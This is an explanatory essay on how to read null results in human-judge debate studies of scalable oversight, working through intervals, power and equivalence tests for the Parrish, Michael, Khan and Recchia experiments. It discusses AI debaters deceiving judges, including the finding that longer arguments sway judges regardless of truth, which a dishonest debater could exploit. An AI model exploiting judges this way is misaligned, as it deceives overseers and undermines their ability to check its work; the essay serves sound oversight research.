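# When a Null Result in a Human-Judge Debate Study Means "No Effect"

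## Human-judge experiments and what a null result is

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people who check their work, proposed by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei in 2018. Two copies of a system argue for opposing answers to a question, and a person who could not have answered it alone decides which side is right. Debate is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to give AI systems reliable feedback on work that people cannot check directly. Since 2022, several groups have tested whether people judge answers more accurately with the help of a debate. Some found that they do. Others found no statistically significant difference, which can mean that debate does not help, or that the experiment was too small or too narrow to show whether it does.

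### Why the judge is a person

Companies train AI assistants partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people score the system's outputs and training pushes the system towards outputs that score well. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that raters who cannot tell true outputs from false ones will train a system to sound truthful, whether or not it is. Debate should help because each side has a reason to expose the other's false claims, but whether it does depends on the person judging.

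Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), compared debate to an amplifier. It improves the judgment of people who change their minds when someone exposes their bias, and worsens the judgment of people who welcome arguments that flatter it. Their intuition was that a threshold of ability separates the two groups. Better machine learning cannot show which side of that threshold real people are on, so they proposed all-human experiments, with people playing the AI debaters.

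Such an experiment needs a way to mark the judge's answers, but the method exists for questions that nobody can mark. The usual solution is sandwiching, a design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a first test of it in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Researchers pick a task on which ordinary participants do badly and specialists do well. The participants work with an AI system and without help from the specialists, who only check the result at the end. Bowman and colleagues simplified this by replacing the specialists with an answer key. The participants are then in roughly the position people would be in with a far more capable system, except that the experimenters know the correct answers.

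Many debate experiments use long stories to separate experts from non-experts. Julian Michael explained in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that repeatable test settings are hard to find, and that reading a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words makes someone an expert on it compared with anyone who hasn't read it.

### One question, two arguments

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) includes a question about the main concern of an alien ship that has captured a group of people. The right answer is to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is to deliver them unharmed to the bounty hunters hunting them. The writer defending the right answer quotes the ship's machine, which tells the captives that its masters will be displeased if they arrive damaged, and adds that the story never mentions bounty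 hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer quotes the same line as a hint of bounty hunters, arguing that they typically want their captives undamaged. A reader without the story can't check these claims against it and has only the arguments and quotations to go on.

The person without it is the *judge*, who must pick the right answer without the knowledge that the experts have. The *expertise gap* is what the experts know or can do that the judge cannot; here it is the text of the story. In a *debate*, two experts argue for opposing answers before the judge. In a *consultancy*, one expert argues for a single answer, and the experimenters assign that answer so that it is correct half the time. A judge who believed every consultant would therefore score 50%, no better than with a coin. (In *open consultancy* the expert chooses which answer to defend, and a trusting judge scores as well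 as the expert does.)

Michael and colleagues, who introduced consultancy as a comparison for debate, designed their study to preserve the knowledge gap between judges and debaters. Judges saw none of the story except what was quoted to them. Each debater could write up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation verified by the software, and the average human debate revealed 3.5% of the text. In 91% of debates, the judge's opening estimate was between 45% and 55%, so judges were in effect guessing before the arguments began. Consultants got twice the space of a single debater, so judges had the same amount to read per round in both protocols.

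*Accuracy gain* is the judges' accuracy under one protocol minus their accuracy under a comparison condition, in percentage points. It depends heavily on which comparison is used. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) measured 88% accuracy for people judging debates, 78% for people questioning a consultant and 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers. Debate therefore produced a gain of 10 points over consultancy and 28 points over no help.

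Other studies make different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues compared judges who had the story and selected quotations with judges who also had the arguments. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) compared debate with consultancy on disputed claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared the same judges' answers before and after a debate. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether arguments for both answers improved on open consultancy.

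### From two percentages to an interval

Suppose that judges see n₁ debates and get a share p₁ of them right, and that they see n₂ consultancies and get a share p₂ right. The estimated accuracy gain is p₁ − p₂. A rerun with new judges and new questions would give a somewhat different number, and the *standard error* measures how far the estimate typically moves between one run and another:

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

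Each term is the variance of the accuracy in one arm (one of the groups being compared). Quadrupling the number of judgments halves the standard error. The formula assumes that judgments are independent, but real studies reuse judges, stories and questions, which usually makes the true uncertainty larger than the formula gives. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their tests make this assumption and that it is not strictly true.

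The 95% *confidence interval* runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. It contains the values of the true difference that a test with a 5% error rate would not reject. Over many repeated studies, about 95% of intervals built this way contain the true value.

The *p-value* is calculated for one candidate value of the true difference, usually zero. It is the probability that chance would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true difference were zero. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05, which is roughly when the 95% interval excludes zero. A *null result* is a comparison whose difference is not significant.

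In a hypothetical study with 100 judgments in each arm, judges get 75 of the 100 debates right and 75 of the 100 consultancies. The estimated gain is zero and the p-value is 1, the highest possible, so the null result is as clear as it can be. The standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25/100 + 0.75 × 0.25/100) = 0.061, or 6.1 points, and the confidence interval runs from −12 to +12 points, which includes both a true gain and a true loss of 10 points. Testing the claim that debate adds exactly 10 points on the same data would give a p-value of about 0.10, which is not significant either.

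Ten points is also the gain over consultancy that Khan and colleagues found, and that Michael and colleagues found with human debaters (84% against 74%). A study of this size could observe a gain of exactly zero and still not rule out a true gain that large. With 400 judgments in each arm, the interval would shrink to plus or minus 6 points, and an observed gain of zero would rule out a true gain of 10.

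Daniël Lakens's textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* describes inferring "there is no effect" from "p > 0.05" as a very common logical error. Daniel Nettle's textbook chapter *Equivalence testing* distinguishes non-significant studies that show there is no effect big enough to matter from those that leave the question undecided. The invented study leaves the question undecided for anyone who would care about a gain of 10 points.

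The error also appears in recent work on debate. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues asked one group of judges about the claim they had just seen debated and another group about a related claim. The groups' accuracy differed by 0.8 points, with an interval from −15.0 to +13.3, and they take this as a sign that the benefit of debate transfers to the related claim. They may be right, but the interval also allows for accuracy on the related claim to be 13 points lower, and accuracy on the debated claim improved by only 16 points from before the debate to after it.

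*Power* is the probability that a study of a given size detects a true effect of a given size. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. If the true accuracies behind the invented study were 85% with debate and 75% with consultancy, its power would be about 43%, so most studies like it would find no significant difference despite a real gain of 10 points.

A power figure applies to only one comparison, which readers can easily overlook when a paper says its sample was large enough. Carro and colleagues calculated that 200 participants would give them 80% power to detect a medium-sized interaction between the protocol and the judges' prior beliefs. Recchia and colleagues calculated that 192 participants would give them 85% power to detect a small accuracy advantage for people who had talked with the model over the model alone. Neither figure gives the power to detect a difference between two protocols.

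### Imprecise estimates and unsuitable set-ups

The invented study is uninformative because its estimate is imprecise, and collecting more judgments would fix that. But if debate could not have shown a benefit in the study's set-up, even ten thousand judgments would only give a narrow interval around zero. That result would be correct for the set-up but would leave open whether debate helps under other conditions.

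This can happen when the expertise gap is missing. On each of their two tasks, Bowman and colleagues set aside one of the five participants because that person did better alone than the model did. On the reading task, that person scored 89%, while the other four averaged 49%. A protocol can't improve such a judge's accuracy by much. This can also happen when accuracy in the comparison condition is close to the ceiling, which may be below 100%. Michael and colleagues estimate that flawed and ambiguous questions cap accuracy in their experiment at about 92.5%.

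A study's format can also leave out whatever would have made debate useful. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), two writers composed their arguments independently, so neither could point out the other's mistakes. The judges had 90 seconds with the arguments and the full text. Parrish and colleagues say their null result is "not strong evidence against the broad potential usefulness" of a debate-style set-up.

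A study can be both imprecise and unsuitably set up. In the summer of 2023, Michael and colleagues also ran 87 debates and 76 consultancies with GPT-4 in the role of the experts. Judges were right in 78% of the debates and 80% of the consultancies. The paper's introduction reports "no difference" between the two, while the results section, more carefully, reports no significant difference. Samples of this size support only the more careful wording, because the formula above gives an interval slightly wider than the one in the invented example.

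GPT-4 was also bad at deceiving judges. In consultancies, judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Debate is meant to protect judges from persuasive falsehoods, and this experiment contained few of them. A thousand more GPT-4 debates would have narrowed the interval without fixing that problem. Michael and colleagues suggest that models of the time may not yet have argued or deceived well enough for debate to make a difference.

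Published null results about debate can be read in four ways. The first is that they count against debate, because the two 2022 experiments gave judges arguments for both answers and accuracy did not rise. The second is that they are weak evidence about debate, because those experiments lacked the conditions under which it should work, such as a judge who cannot see the text and debaters who answer each other over several rounds. The third is that some of the reported gains may be no firmer than the nulls, because they rest on a few hundred judgments or fewer. The fourth is that a null is evidence of no effect only if its confidence interval excludes every gain large enough to matter, which statisticians check with an equivalence test.

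## The view that the 2022 null results count against debate

A group at New York University ran both 2022 tests of debate, using people as the experts and the judges. In the first, judges who read skilled writers' arguments were no more accurate than judges who did not. In the second, other writers rebutted those arguments, and accuracy still did not rise.

Using human writers made this a favourable test of debate. *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (Bowman, 2022), a post about the group's first experiment, explains that language models of the time were limited on long texts, so skilled, well-rewarded people would better show whether debate could work. If their arguments did not help a judge, it is hard to see how a 2022 model's clumsier arguments would have.

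### The single-turn study

The questions came from QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions about texts of roughly 5,000 words, mostly science fiction. Each question had four possible answers. Parrish and colleagues kept the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, which they chose using data from earlier readers. A wrong answer qualified if at least three in five hurried readers had chosen it, or if more than half of those who had read the whole text named it the best distractor. The researchers dropped questions that had no such answer.

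Fourteen freelance writers, chosen from 112 applicants, read the stories. For each question, a writer argued for one of the two answers in up to 500 characters and attached one to three quotations, called *snippets*. Each time a judge chose the answer a writer had defended, the researchers paid the writer 10 cents if the answer was right and 50 cents if it was wrong, so writers had good reason to try even when defending a wrong answer.

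The judges were 194 workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, who had scored at least 90% on a short reading test. A worker read the question and both answers, then started a 90-second timer and saw one of three things:

- the story alone
- the story with both writers' snippets
- the story with the snippets and the arguments

Clicking a snippet took the worker to its place in the story. Workers rotated through the three conditions and never judged the same question twice. Three workers judged each question in each condition. Workers received a base payment of 15 cents, plus 40 cents for a correct answer.

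Parrish and colleagues show overall accuracy only in a chart, but an appendix gives percentages for three groups of questions, sorted by who had found the wrong answer tempting. The last column below is calculated by subtraction.

| Who found the wrong answer tempting | Story alone | Story and snippets | Story, snippets and arguments | Change from adding arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried readers and full readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% | −1.6 |
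| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% | −2.8 |
| Full readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% | −4.6 |

In every row, accuracy was lower with the arguments. The top row covers about half of the questions. If it covers exactly half, adding arguments lowered overall accuracy by 2.2 to 3.1 points, no matter how the remaining questions are split between the other two rows. By the same calculation, adding snippets to the story raised accuracy by 4.5 to 7.5 points.

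The improvement from snippets shows that this experiment could detect a benefit. The arguments did not raise accuracy further, though there was room for it to rise. Bowman notes that people who read the stories without a time limit get about 90% of QuALITY questions right, some 17 points above the workers who had snippets.

Several other results make it harder to blame the null result on careless workers. About one task in ten was a check with an obvious answer, and the median worker got 88.9% of these right. Most workers finished before the time limit, taking a median of 57 seconds with arguments and 54 seconds with snippets alone. In a pilot, limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds produced nearly the same accuracy. Workers improved by about four points with practice, but by a similar amount in every condition, so they did not seem to be learning how to use the arguments.

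Some workers ignored the arguments, which could have diluted a benefit, but not by much. Of the 91 who answered a follow-up survey, 51 said they had used the arguments and 21 said they had stopped or never started, often because the arguments had misled them. If 23% of workers ignored the arguments, the average effect on everyone else would be only about 1.3 times the effect on the whole group. Workers who reported reading the arguments were also no more accurate with them than workers who reported ignoring them, so the survey gave no evidence of a hidden benefit.

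The arguments did influence people's choices. For every ten extra words in an argument, the share of workers choosing that answer rose by 1.2 points, compared with workers who saw only the story. Arguments for right and wrong answers did not differ significantly in length, so workers were responding to a feature that carried no information about which answer was right. This should worry supporters of debate because, although the effect is small, a persuasive and dishonest debater could exploit it.

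### How precise the single-turn result is

Parrish and colleagues report no confidence interval for the effect of the arguments, and estimating one requires the number of judgments. They released 2,944 arguments, two for each question, which makes 1,472 questions. That is close to the total of about 1,490 implied by their 112 stories with an average of 13.3 questions each. Three workers judged each question in each condition, which makes 4,416 judgments per condition and 13,248 in total, an average of 68 per worker.

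The full experiment was probably larger, because the researchers withheld arguments about stories in QuALITY's private test set. With two writers per story and at most 26 stories per writer, the fourteen writers could have covered up to 182 stories and roughly 2,400 questions. The calculation below uses the smaller, released number, which makes the interval wider.

With accuracy at about 73% without arguments and 71% with them, the standard error of the difference is

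SE = √(0.73 × 0.27/4,416 + 0.71 × 0.29/4,416) = 0.0096

The 95% interval is therefore the estimate plus or minus 1.9 points. It runs from −4.1 to −0.3 if the true average in the data is −2.2, and from −5.0 to −1.2 if the average is −3.1. Both intervals exclude zero, so on this calculation the result is a small, statistically significant loss rather than a null.

However, the formula wrongly treats all 4,416 judgments as independent. Three workers judged each question, and they may have tended to be right or wrong together. In the worst realistic case, the three always agreed, and a question's difficulty without arguments was unrelated to its difficulty with them. Three judgments would then provide no more information than one, so the variance would be three times as large and the margin would be 3.2 points. The actual margin should be smaller, because the same questions appeared in both conditions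 and differences in their difficulty largely cancel out.

Arguments may also help some workers more than others, which adds uncertainty. Suppose individual workers' true gains have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the study effectively had only 102 workers, the number who completed at least ten tasks in every condition. Combined with the worst case for questions, this gives a margin of 3.8 points, which puts the upper end of the interval between +0.7 and +1.6.

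Under these pessimistic assumptions, the interval includes zero, so there is no longer evidence of harm. The interval still excludes a gain of two points or more, whereas the GPT-4 comparison by Michael and colleagues could not exclude a gain of 10. If a gain of two points is too small to matter, the single-turn study provides an informative null result about adding these arguments to these snippets.

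Missed deadlines are unlikely to have hidden a large gain from the arguments. Workers who gave no answer before the task closed were marked incorrect, and this may have counted against the arguments because those who saw them had more to read. But workers had 30 extra seconds to answer after the timer ran out, and most finished well before that.

### The two-turn study

The writers in the single-turn study did not respond to each other. Paul Christiano, one of debate's proposers, commented on Bowman's post that he strongly suspected debates with several turns could handle these questions. He added that a failure would be a "pretty significant update" about debate or human reasoning. Later that year, the group published its two-turn experiment.

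Parrish and colleagues hired new writers to rebut the existing arguments, and the writers did what the experiment asked of them. The researchers checked a random sample from four stories and found that 90% of the rebuttals supporting right answers, and 85% of those supporting wrong ones, clearly responded to the argument they were meant to attack. The arguments and rebuttals averaged above seven for quality on a ten-point scale.

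The judges were also better prepared. The researchers hired 32 freelancers from 144 applicants, ran a pilot, and kept the 16 who performed best when they could see the story. These judges had up to five minutes for each judgment. If Irving and Askell are right about a threshold of ability, selecting the best judges should have given debate a better chance.

Each judge answered a question once, then again after seeing the material from the second round. In one condition they saw the arguments, and in the other only the story and the snippets. They answered on a seven-point slider whose middle position meant abstaining. Under the original payment scheme, abstaining paid off for a judge less than 60% sure. The judges were more confident than the researchers had expected, so a later scheme raised the threshold to 75%.

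The table gives the percentage of judgments that were correct, with abstentions counted as not correct. The final column gives the percentage with abstentions left out, recalculated from the published percentages.

| Payment scheme | Judgment | Without arguments | With arguments | Change | Change without abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain if under 60% sure | First | 74.8% | 72.8% | −2.0 | −3.3 |
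| Abstain if under 60% sure | Second | 74.8% | 72.2% | −2.6 | −3.3 |
| Abstain if under 75% sure | First | 63.3% | 60.6% | −2.7 | −0.2 |
| Abstain if under 75% sure | Second | 66.7% | 64.7% | −2.0 | 0.0 |

None of the four comparisons shows a gain. They are not independent, because the same judges appear in all of them and the second judgments were about the same questions as the first. Still, a loss of two to three points is close to what the single-turn study found with a different and much larger group of judges.

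The table also gives a rough check on whether the rebuttals helped. Under the original payment scheme, accuracy fell by 0.6 points between the first and second judgments with arguments and did not change without them. Under the later scheme, it rose by 4.1 points with arguments and 3.4 points without them. The difference due to the rebuttals was therefore −0.6 points under the original scheme and +0.7 under the later one. Letting writers answer each other was the reason for running the new experiment, but it made almost no difference to these averages.

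Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, got a similar result using AI models as both debaters and judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. Removing the rebuttal rounds made no measurable difference to the judges' performance. However, in three of the five pairs of models, a single critique of the proposed answer gave the judge a substantial advantage over hearing only from the model that had produced it, so the result is not a second failure of debate.

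### How precise the two-turn result is

Parrish and colleagues tested their results with a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which compares each judge's performance across conditions. They found no significant effect of arguments on accuracy, and no sign that the effect depended on the payment scheme or on whether the judgment was the first or the second. They do not report a confidence interval for the effect of arguments.

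They do report a test statistic for the payment scheme, written as F(1,12). In a test of this kind, the second number is one less than the number of judges, so the analysis seems to have included 13 of the 16. For a comparison between two conditions, the test is equivalent to calculating each judge's accuracy gain and asking whether the average gain differs from zero. The margin of error is

margin = t × s/√n

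Here n is the number of judges and s is the standard deviation of their individual gains. The multiplier t is 2.18 for 13 judges, instead of the usual 1.96, because a sample this small gives only a rough estimate of s. The paper does not give s. If s was 10 points, the margin was 2.18 × 10/√13, or about 6 points, and an observed change of −2 points would have an interval from −8 to +4.

Ten points is an assumption, but a plausible one. If each judge answered 50 questions in each condition, with a 75% chance of answering correctly in both, the differences between judges' two scores would have a standard deviation of nearly 9 points by chance alone. Real differences in how judges respond to arguments would increase it. If s were 5 points, the margin would be 3, and if it were 15, the margin would be 9.

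With s at 10 points, the study had about a 90% chance of detecting a true gain of 10 points, but less than a 40% chance of detecting a gain of 5. Its null result is reasonable evidence that the arguments did not produce a large improvement, but on its own it cannot distinguish a modest improvement from none.

### What the papers conclude

The single-turn study is more precise than the two-turn study, and its conclusion is more cautious. In the single-turn paper, Parrish and colleagues write that the set-up had little or no effect on accuracy, that this may be specific to the task, and that the result is not strong evidence against debate in general. In the abstract of the two-turn paper, Parrish and colleagues conclude that "debate is not a helpful format" for reading-comprehension questions, though they add in the conclusion that it may still help in other settings, such as highly technical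 tasks.

The two-turn abstract makes a stronger claim than a study with 13 judges can support. The two experiments together make the claim more credible, but the precise evidence comes from the single-turn study, in which no one could respond to anyone else. For debates with rebuttals, the data rule out a gain of more than about four points only if the judges' individual gains varied by no more than about 10 points.

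The two-turn paper also suggests that debate can harm accuracy, particularly when judges have little reason to abstain. This is based on a loss of 3.3 points under the original payment scheme and almost no loss under the later one. Parrish and colleagues acknowledge that the loss was not statistically significant, and their test found no interaction between arguments and the payment scheme, so the data do not show that the harm depends on the incentive to abstain. The single-turn data are better evidence of harm, although the paper does not claim it, and the strength of that evidence depends on how independent the judgments were.

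Later researchers have cited both studies for different claims. Carro and colleagues cite them as showing that short debates don't improve judges' accuracy on QuALITY when judges have incomplete access to information. That is a fair summary of the single-turn result if readers understand that the judges could open the whole story and lacked only the time to read it.

Elasky and colleagues cite the 2022 null results and the work of Khan and colleagues to support the claim that debate's advantage over consultancy weakens when the judge can see the text. They take this as a sign that some of debate's benefit comes from finding evidence for the judge rather than helping the judge check it. The single-turn results fit this explanation well, because the quotations helped and the arguments did not. But neither 2022 experiment included a consultancy condition, so neither can show whether debate's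 advantage over consultancy shrank.

### What the arguments were added to

In both experiments, the judges without arguments still saw the snippets the two writers had chosen to support their cases. The experiments therefore compared a debate with the same debate minus the writers' own words. Much of a debater's work is finding the passages that best support one side, and both groups of judges benefited from that work.

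In the single-turn study, workers who saw the snippets and the arguments were between 2.4 and 4.5 points more accurate than workers who saw only the story. Treating the judgments as independent gives a margin of error of 1.9 points, which makes the gain statistically significant. Under the worst-case assumption about questions, the margin is 3.3 points and the lower estimate is no longer significant. Either way, the average favours debate. The two-turn study had no story-only condition, because the single-turn study had already found that snippets help.

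The data therefore support the claim that written arguments added nothing useful to the quotations, but not the claim that judges gained nothing from having two opposing experts. Somebody designing a system to supervise AI could reasonably conclude from these experiments that two models should each select evidence for a different answer, and that the judge should read only that evidence. This protocol would be simpler than debate but would keep the competition between opposing sides.

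### From these questions to debate in general

The people closest to the experiments disagreed about how much a failure would mean. Bowman called the single-turn result a "very slight update" towards thinking that debate is difficult to use in practice. After the two-turn result, he wrote that his group was still broadly optimistic about debate, but not on this task or with such tight limits on time and discussion. Christiano had expected a failure of multi-turn debate to be much more informative. However, he had also said that successful debates on these questions might have to become quite complicated, and the two-turn experiment allowed only one round of written rebuttals.

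In another comment on the post, Beth Barnes offered some independent support for a broader concern. Her own experiments with debates about a short story had led her to expect that debate would not work reliably on such questions. When a question depended on what the text implied, human debaters often could not explain their reading. They relied on style, word choice and general expectations about stories, and could not turn these into claims that an opponent could challenge. If that is right, more time and more turns might not help with questions of interpretation, which are also common outside fiction.

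How far the null results should lower confidence in debate depends on how likely they would have been if debate does work in general. Someone might start with a 50% estimate that it works and assume that a null was certain if it doesn't. If they also thought a working method would fail a test this short 80% of the time, the null should lower their estimate to 44%. If they thought it would fail only 30% of the time, their estimate should fall to 23%. Adding more judges would not settle which failure rate is right, because that depends on whether a few hundred characters of argument, read under time pressure by someone who can also search the story, is a fair test of debate.

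## The view that the null results say little about debate

Some researchers think the early experiments would probably have found no gain even if debate works. Michael and colleagues, from the same group as the 2022 studies, point out that debates in those studies ended after one or two turns, judges could not question the debaters, and judges could skim the story instead of relying on the arguments. Supporters of this view also say that debate has difficulty outperforming consultancy when the expertise gap is small, and that human debates take so much work that samples stay small.

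All of these reasons except the shortage of data concern the set-up rather than precision. Different reasons apply to different experiments, so nobody can use the whole list to dismiss any one null result.

### How well each reason holds up

A human debate takes about two person-hours, counting the judge and both debaters. The 154 human debates in the 2023 experiment therefore took about 300 hours, and halving the margin of error would have taken about 1,200. The time required helps to explain why the two-turn study had so few judges, but it doesn't explain the single-turn null result, which is based on thousands of judgments.

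Debates in the 2023 experiment lasted 2.7 rounds on average, not much more than the two turns of the earlier study. Michael and colleagues put more weight on the fact that their debates could always continue than on their length. A debater who might have to defend a false claim has a reason not to make it, even if the judge ends the debate early.

They also found that in 25% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round. The published percentages fit a total of 24 wrongly judged debates, so 25% is six of them. The paper does not report how many judges stopped after one round and were right, so these six cases are weak evidence that stopping early causes mistakes.

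An experiment with AI debaters separates the effect of debate length from that of the debaters' incentives. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael found that an AI judge was equally accurate on one-turn and two-turn debates. They also had pairs of models trained as consultants argue for opposing answers in front of the same judge, and compared them with models trained to debate. With only one turn, the judge sees the same format in both cases, but it was still more accurate when the models had been trained to debate.

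This suggests that competition improves arguments even when nobody gets to reply. But the single-turn study's pay scheme made its writers compete, so a missing incentive to compete doesn't explain its null result, although the writers still had no reason to fear a rebuttal.

There is less evidence about letting judges ask questions. Recchia and colleagues note that Khan and colleagues saw little difference between consultants judges could question and those they could not. Questions may help more in a debate, where a judge can ask one side about the other's claim, but none of these experiments varied that feature alone.

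The small expertise gap is the most convincing reason. A judge who can search the story has another way to find the answer, so even good arguments help less. If a small gap reduces the true gain from 10 points to 5, a study also needs about four times as many judgments to have the same power. However, the arguments in the single-turn study did sway workers' choices, so the workers were not simply ignoring them.

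The 2022 studies had no consultancy condition, so the strength of consultancy as a comparison is irrelevant to them. In later studies, strong consultancy could hide a benefit of debate, because a persistent judge can keep questioning a consultant until it contradicts itself. Elasky and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that consultancy can be artificially weak when the consultant has to defend an answer it would not endorse. Both can be true, and the second could exaggerate a benefit of debate.

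### Whether such reasons could excuse any null

With this many reasons available, a supporter of debate could explain away almost any failure. An explanation offered after the result deserves more credit if it leads to a testable prediction, or if evidence other than the judges' accuracy supports it.

The lack of rebuttals was one such explanation for the single-turn null result, but it failed when the two-turn study added rebuttals and still got a null result. A supporter can reply that one round of rebuttals is too few, but that is a new explanation and needs its own test.

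The explanations in the 2023 paper have more support. Michael and colleagues hid the story from judges, let them ask questions and removed the limit on rounds, and found a significant advantage for debate over consultancy. But they made all these changes at once and also changed the comparison, so their result doesn't show which change mattered. Giving the same debates to some judges who could open the story and others who could not would test the expertise gap on its own.

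Evidence other than the accuracy scores supports their explanation of the GPT-4 null result. In debates, 35% of the material GPT-4 quoted had already been quoted, compared with 3% for human debaters. Judges gave GPT-4 an average of 1.6 on a five-point scale for how well it engaged with its opponent's arguments, and gave humans 2.5. Researchers could have made these measurements and concluded that GPT-4 was a poor debater regardless of the accuracy results.

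The explanation also implies that better AI debaters should produce a gain, and the result of a later experiment is consistent with this. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people judging disputed claims about COVID-19 were right 70.1% of the time after an AI debate and 60.0% after a consultancy. The topic and the judges were different, so this is only indirect support.

Michael and colleagues also suggest that they may not have worked hard enough on GPT-4's prompt. This explanation deserves less weight, because researchers can offer it for any model after any disappointing result. To make it testable, they would have to state in advance how well the model must argue for a null result to count as evidence of no effect.

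### Arguments for both answers: a weak null

Recchia and colleagues ran two studies of simpler protocols. For Study 1, they recruited 192 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. Each person answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. They made a first guess, talked with GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, and then answered again.

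Before the conversation, half of the participants also read an argument by the model for each answer, which amounts to a one-turn debate. The researchers told everyone that the model was usually but not always right. They chose the questions so that the model's own answer was correct on exactly three of the four questions each person saw.

Participants who read both arguments got 73% of the questions right, and the others got 69%. The paper gives no interval for this difference of 4 points. Assuming equal groups and independent judgments, each group made 384 judgments, and the standard error is

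SE = √(0.73 × 0.27/384 + 0.69 × 0.31/384) = 0.033

The 95% interval therefore runs from about −2 to +10 points. The intervals the paper does give for each group's accuracy imply nearly the same range. The researchers' preregistered test compared how much each group improved after talking with the model, and it also found no significant difference (p = 0.43). Neither result is good evidence that the arguments made no difference.

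The study's planned power of 85% to detect an effect of *d* = 0.2 applied only to the comparison with the model alone. *d* is the difference divided by the standard deviation of participants' scores, so 0.2 is about 4 points. A comparison between two groups of 96 people has only about 28% power to detect an effect of that size. If the arguments added 4 points, a study like this would fail to detect it more than two times in three.

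The paper also compares each group with the model, which scored 75%. The group without arguments did significantly worse than the model (p = 0.003), while the group with arguments did not (p = 0.37). These two results don't show that the arguments removed the disadvantage, because that conclusion needs a direct comparison of the two groups, which is inconclusive.

### Talking with the model: an informative negative result

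The same data show much more clearly that people who talked with the model did not do better than the model alone, although Recchia and colleagues had predicted that they would. Participants across both groups scored 71%, with an interval from 68% to 74%, while the model scored 75%. The difference is −4 points, with an interval from about −7 to −1, which excludes any advantage for the participants on questions like these.

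The comparison between the participants and the model is more precise than the comparison between groups. It uses all 192 participants, and the researchers fixed the model's score at 75% when they chose the questions, so only the participants' accuracy was uncertain. An observed 4-point difference was therefore enough for a firm conclusion in this comparison, but not in the one between groups.

This result shows that people who could question GPT-3.5 but could not look anything up would have done better to accept its answers. It isn't evidence against debate, because a protocol could still be useful if it helped them notice when the model was wrong.

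### A gain that the average hides

Some evidence suggests that the arguments did this. On the questions the model got wrong, participants who had read both arguments were more accurate than those who had not (p < 0.001). The analysis was exploratory (not planned in advance), but a p-value this low is hard to dismiss as luck.

Each participant saw one such question, and 72 of the 192 answers were correct. The paper shows the two groups' accuracy on these questions only in a chart, but with 96 answers in each group, a p-value below 0.001 would normally require a difference of more than 20 percentage points.

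Such a large gain can almost disappear from the average. If the model is wrong on a share *w* of the questions, then

overall gain = w × (gain where the model is wrong) + (1 − w) × (gain where the model is right)

Suppose the arguments added 22 points where the model was wrong and subtracted 2 points where it was right. With *w* at 25%, as in this study, the overall gain is 4 points, which matches the observed difference. With *w* at 50%, as in ordinary consultancy, the gain would be 10 points. These two effects are illustrative, but the calculation shows why a study in which the expert is usually right needs a larger sample to detect the same improvement in catching errors.

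The arguments also made people's stated probabilities less accurate overall (p = 0.006). This was partly because people who read them moved less towards the model's answer, which helps only when the model is wrong, and the model in this study was right 75% of the time.

Recchia and colleagues read the conversations behind the 72 correct answers to find out how people resisted the model's mistakes. In 40 cases, participants drew out contradictions or pieced together useful information from several questions. In another 20, GPT-3.5 switched to supporting the correct answer during the conversation. Some of the participants' apparent success at catching errors therefore came from the model's inconsistency, and a more consistent model would give them fewer such opportunities.

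### Research guidelines: a precise null

In Study 2, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK, each of whom answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants first saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. One group also received guidelines from GPT-4 that listed six questions to investigate when checking its answer, but no participants saw a debate.

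The group with guidelines averaged 73%, with a standard deviation of 6 points between people. The group without them averaged 74%, with a standard deviation of 4. The difference was not significant (p = 0.19). If each group had 53 people, the estimated effect is about −1.3 points, with an interval from −3.3 to +0.7.

This null result is informative because it rules out a gain of one point or more from the guidelines on these 48 questions. The calculation treats each person's score as a single observation, so it accounts for repeated judgments by the same person, but it doesn't account for the choice of questions. If the true effect of the guidelines varied between questions with a standard deviation of 10 points, the upper end of the interval would rise to about +2 points.

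The researchers had aimed for 90% power to detect a gain of about 8 points, but participants' scores varied so little that the study had that power for a gain of about 3. One likely reason for the small variation is that participants mostly followed GPT-4. If they had all copied its answers, they would all have scored exactly 75%. The scores of ten people who answered the same questions without AI help had a standard deviation of 12 points.

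So the interval is narrow partly because the participants deferred to the model, which an oversight protocol should prevent. Their confidence in GPT-4's answers rose after they did their own research, even when the answers were wrong. In the later AAAI version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues quote a participant who reasoned that the AI must be correct because they had found nothing that specifically disputed it.

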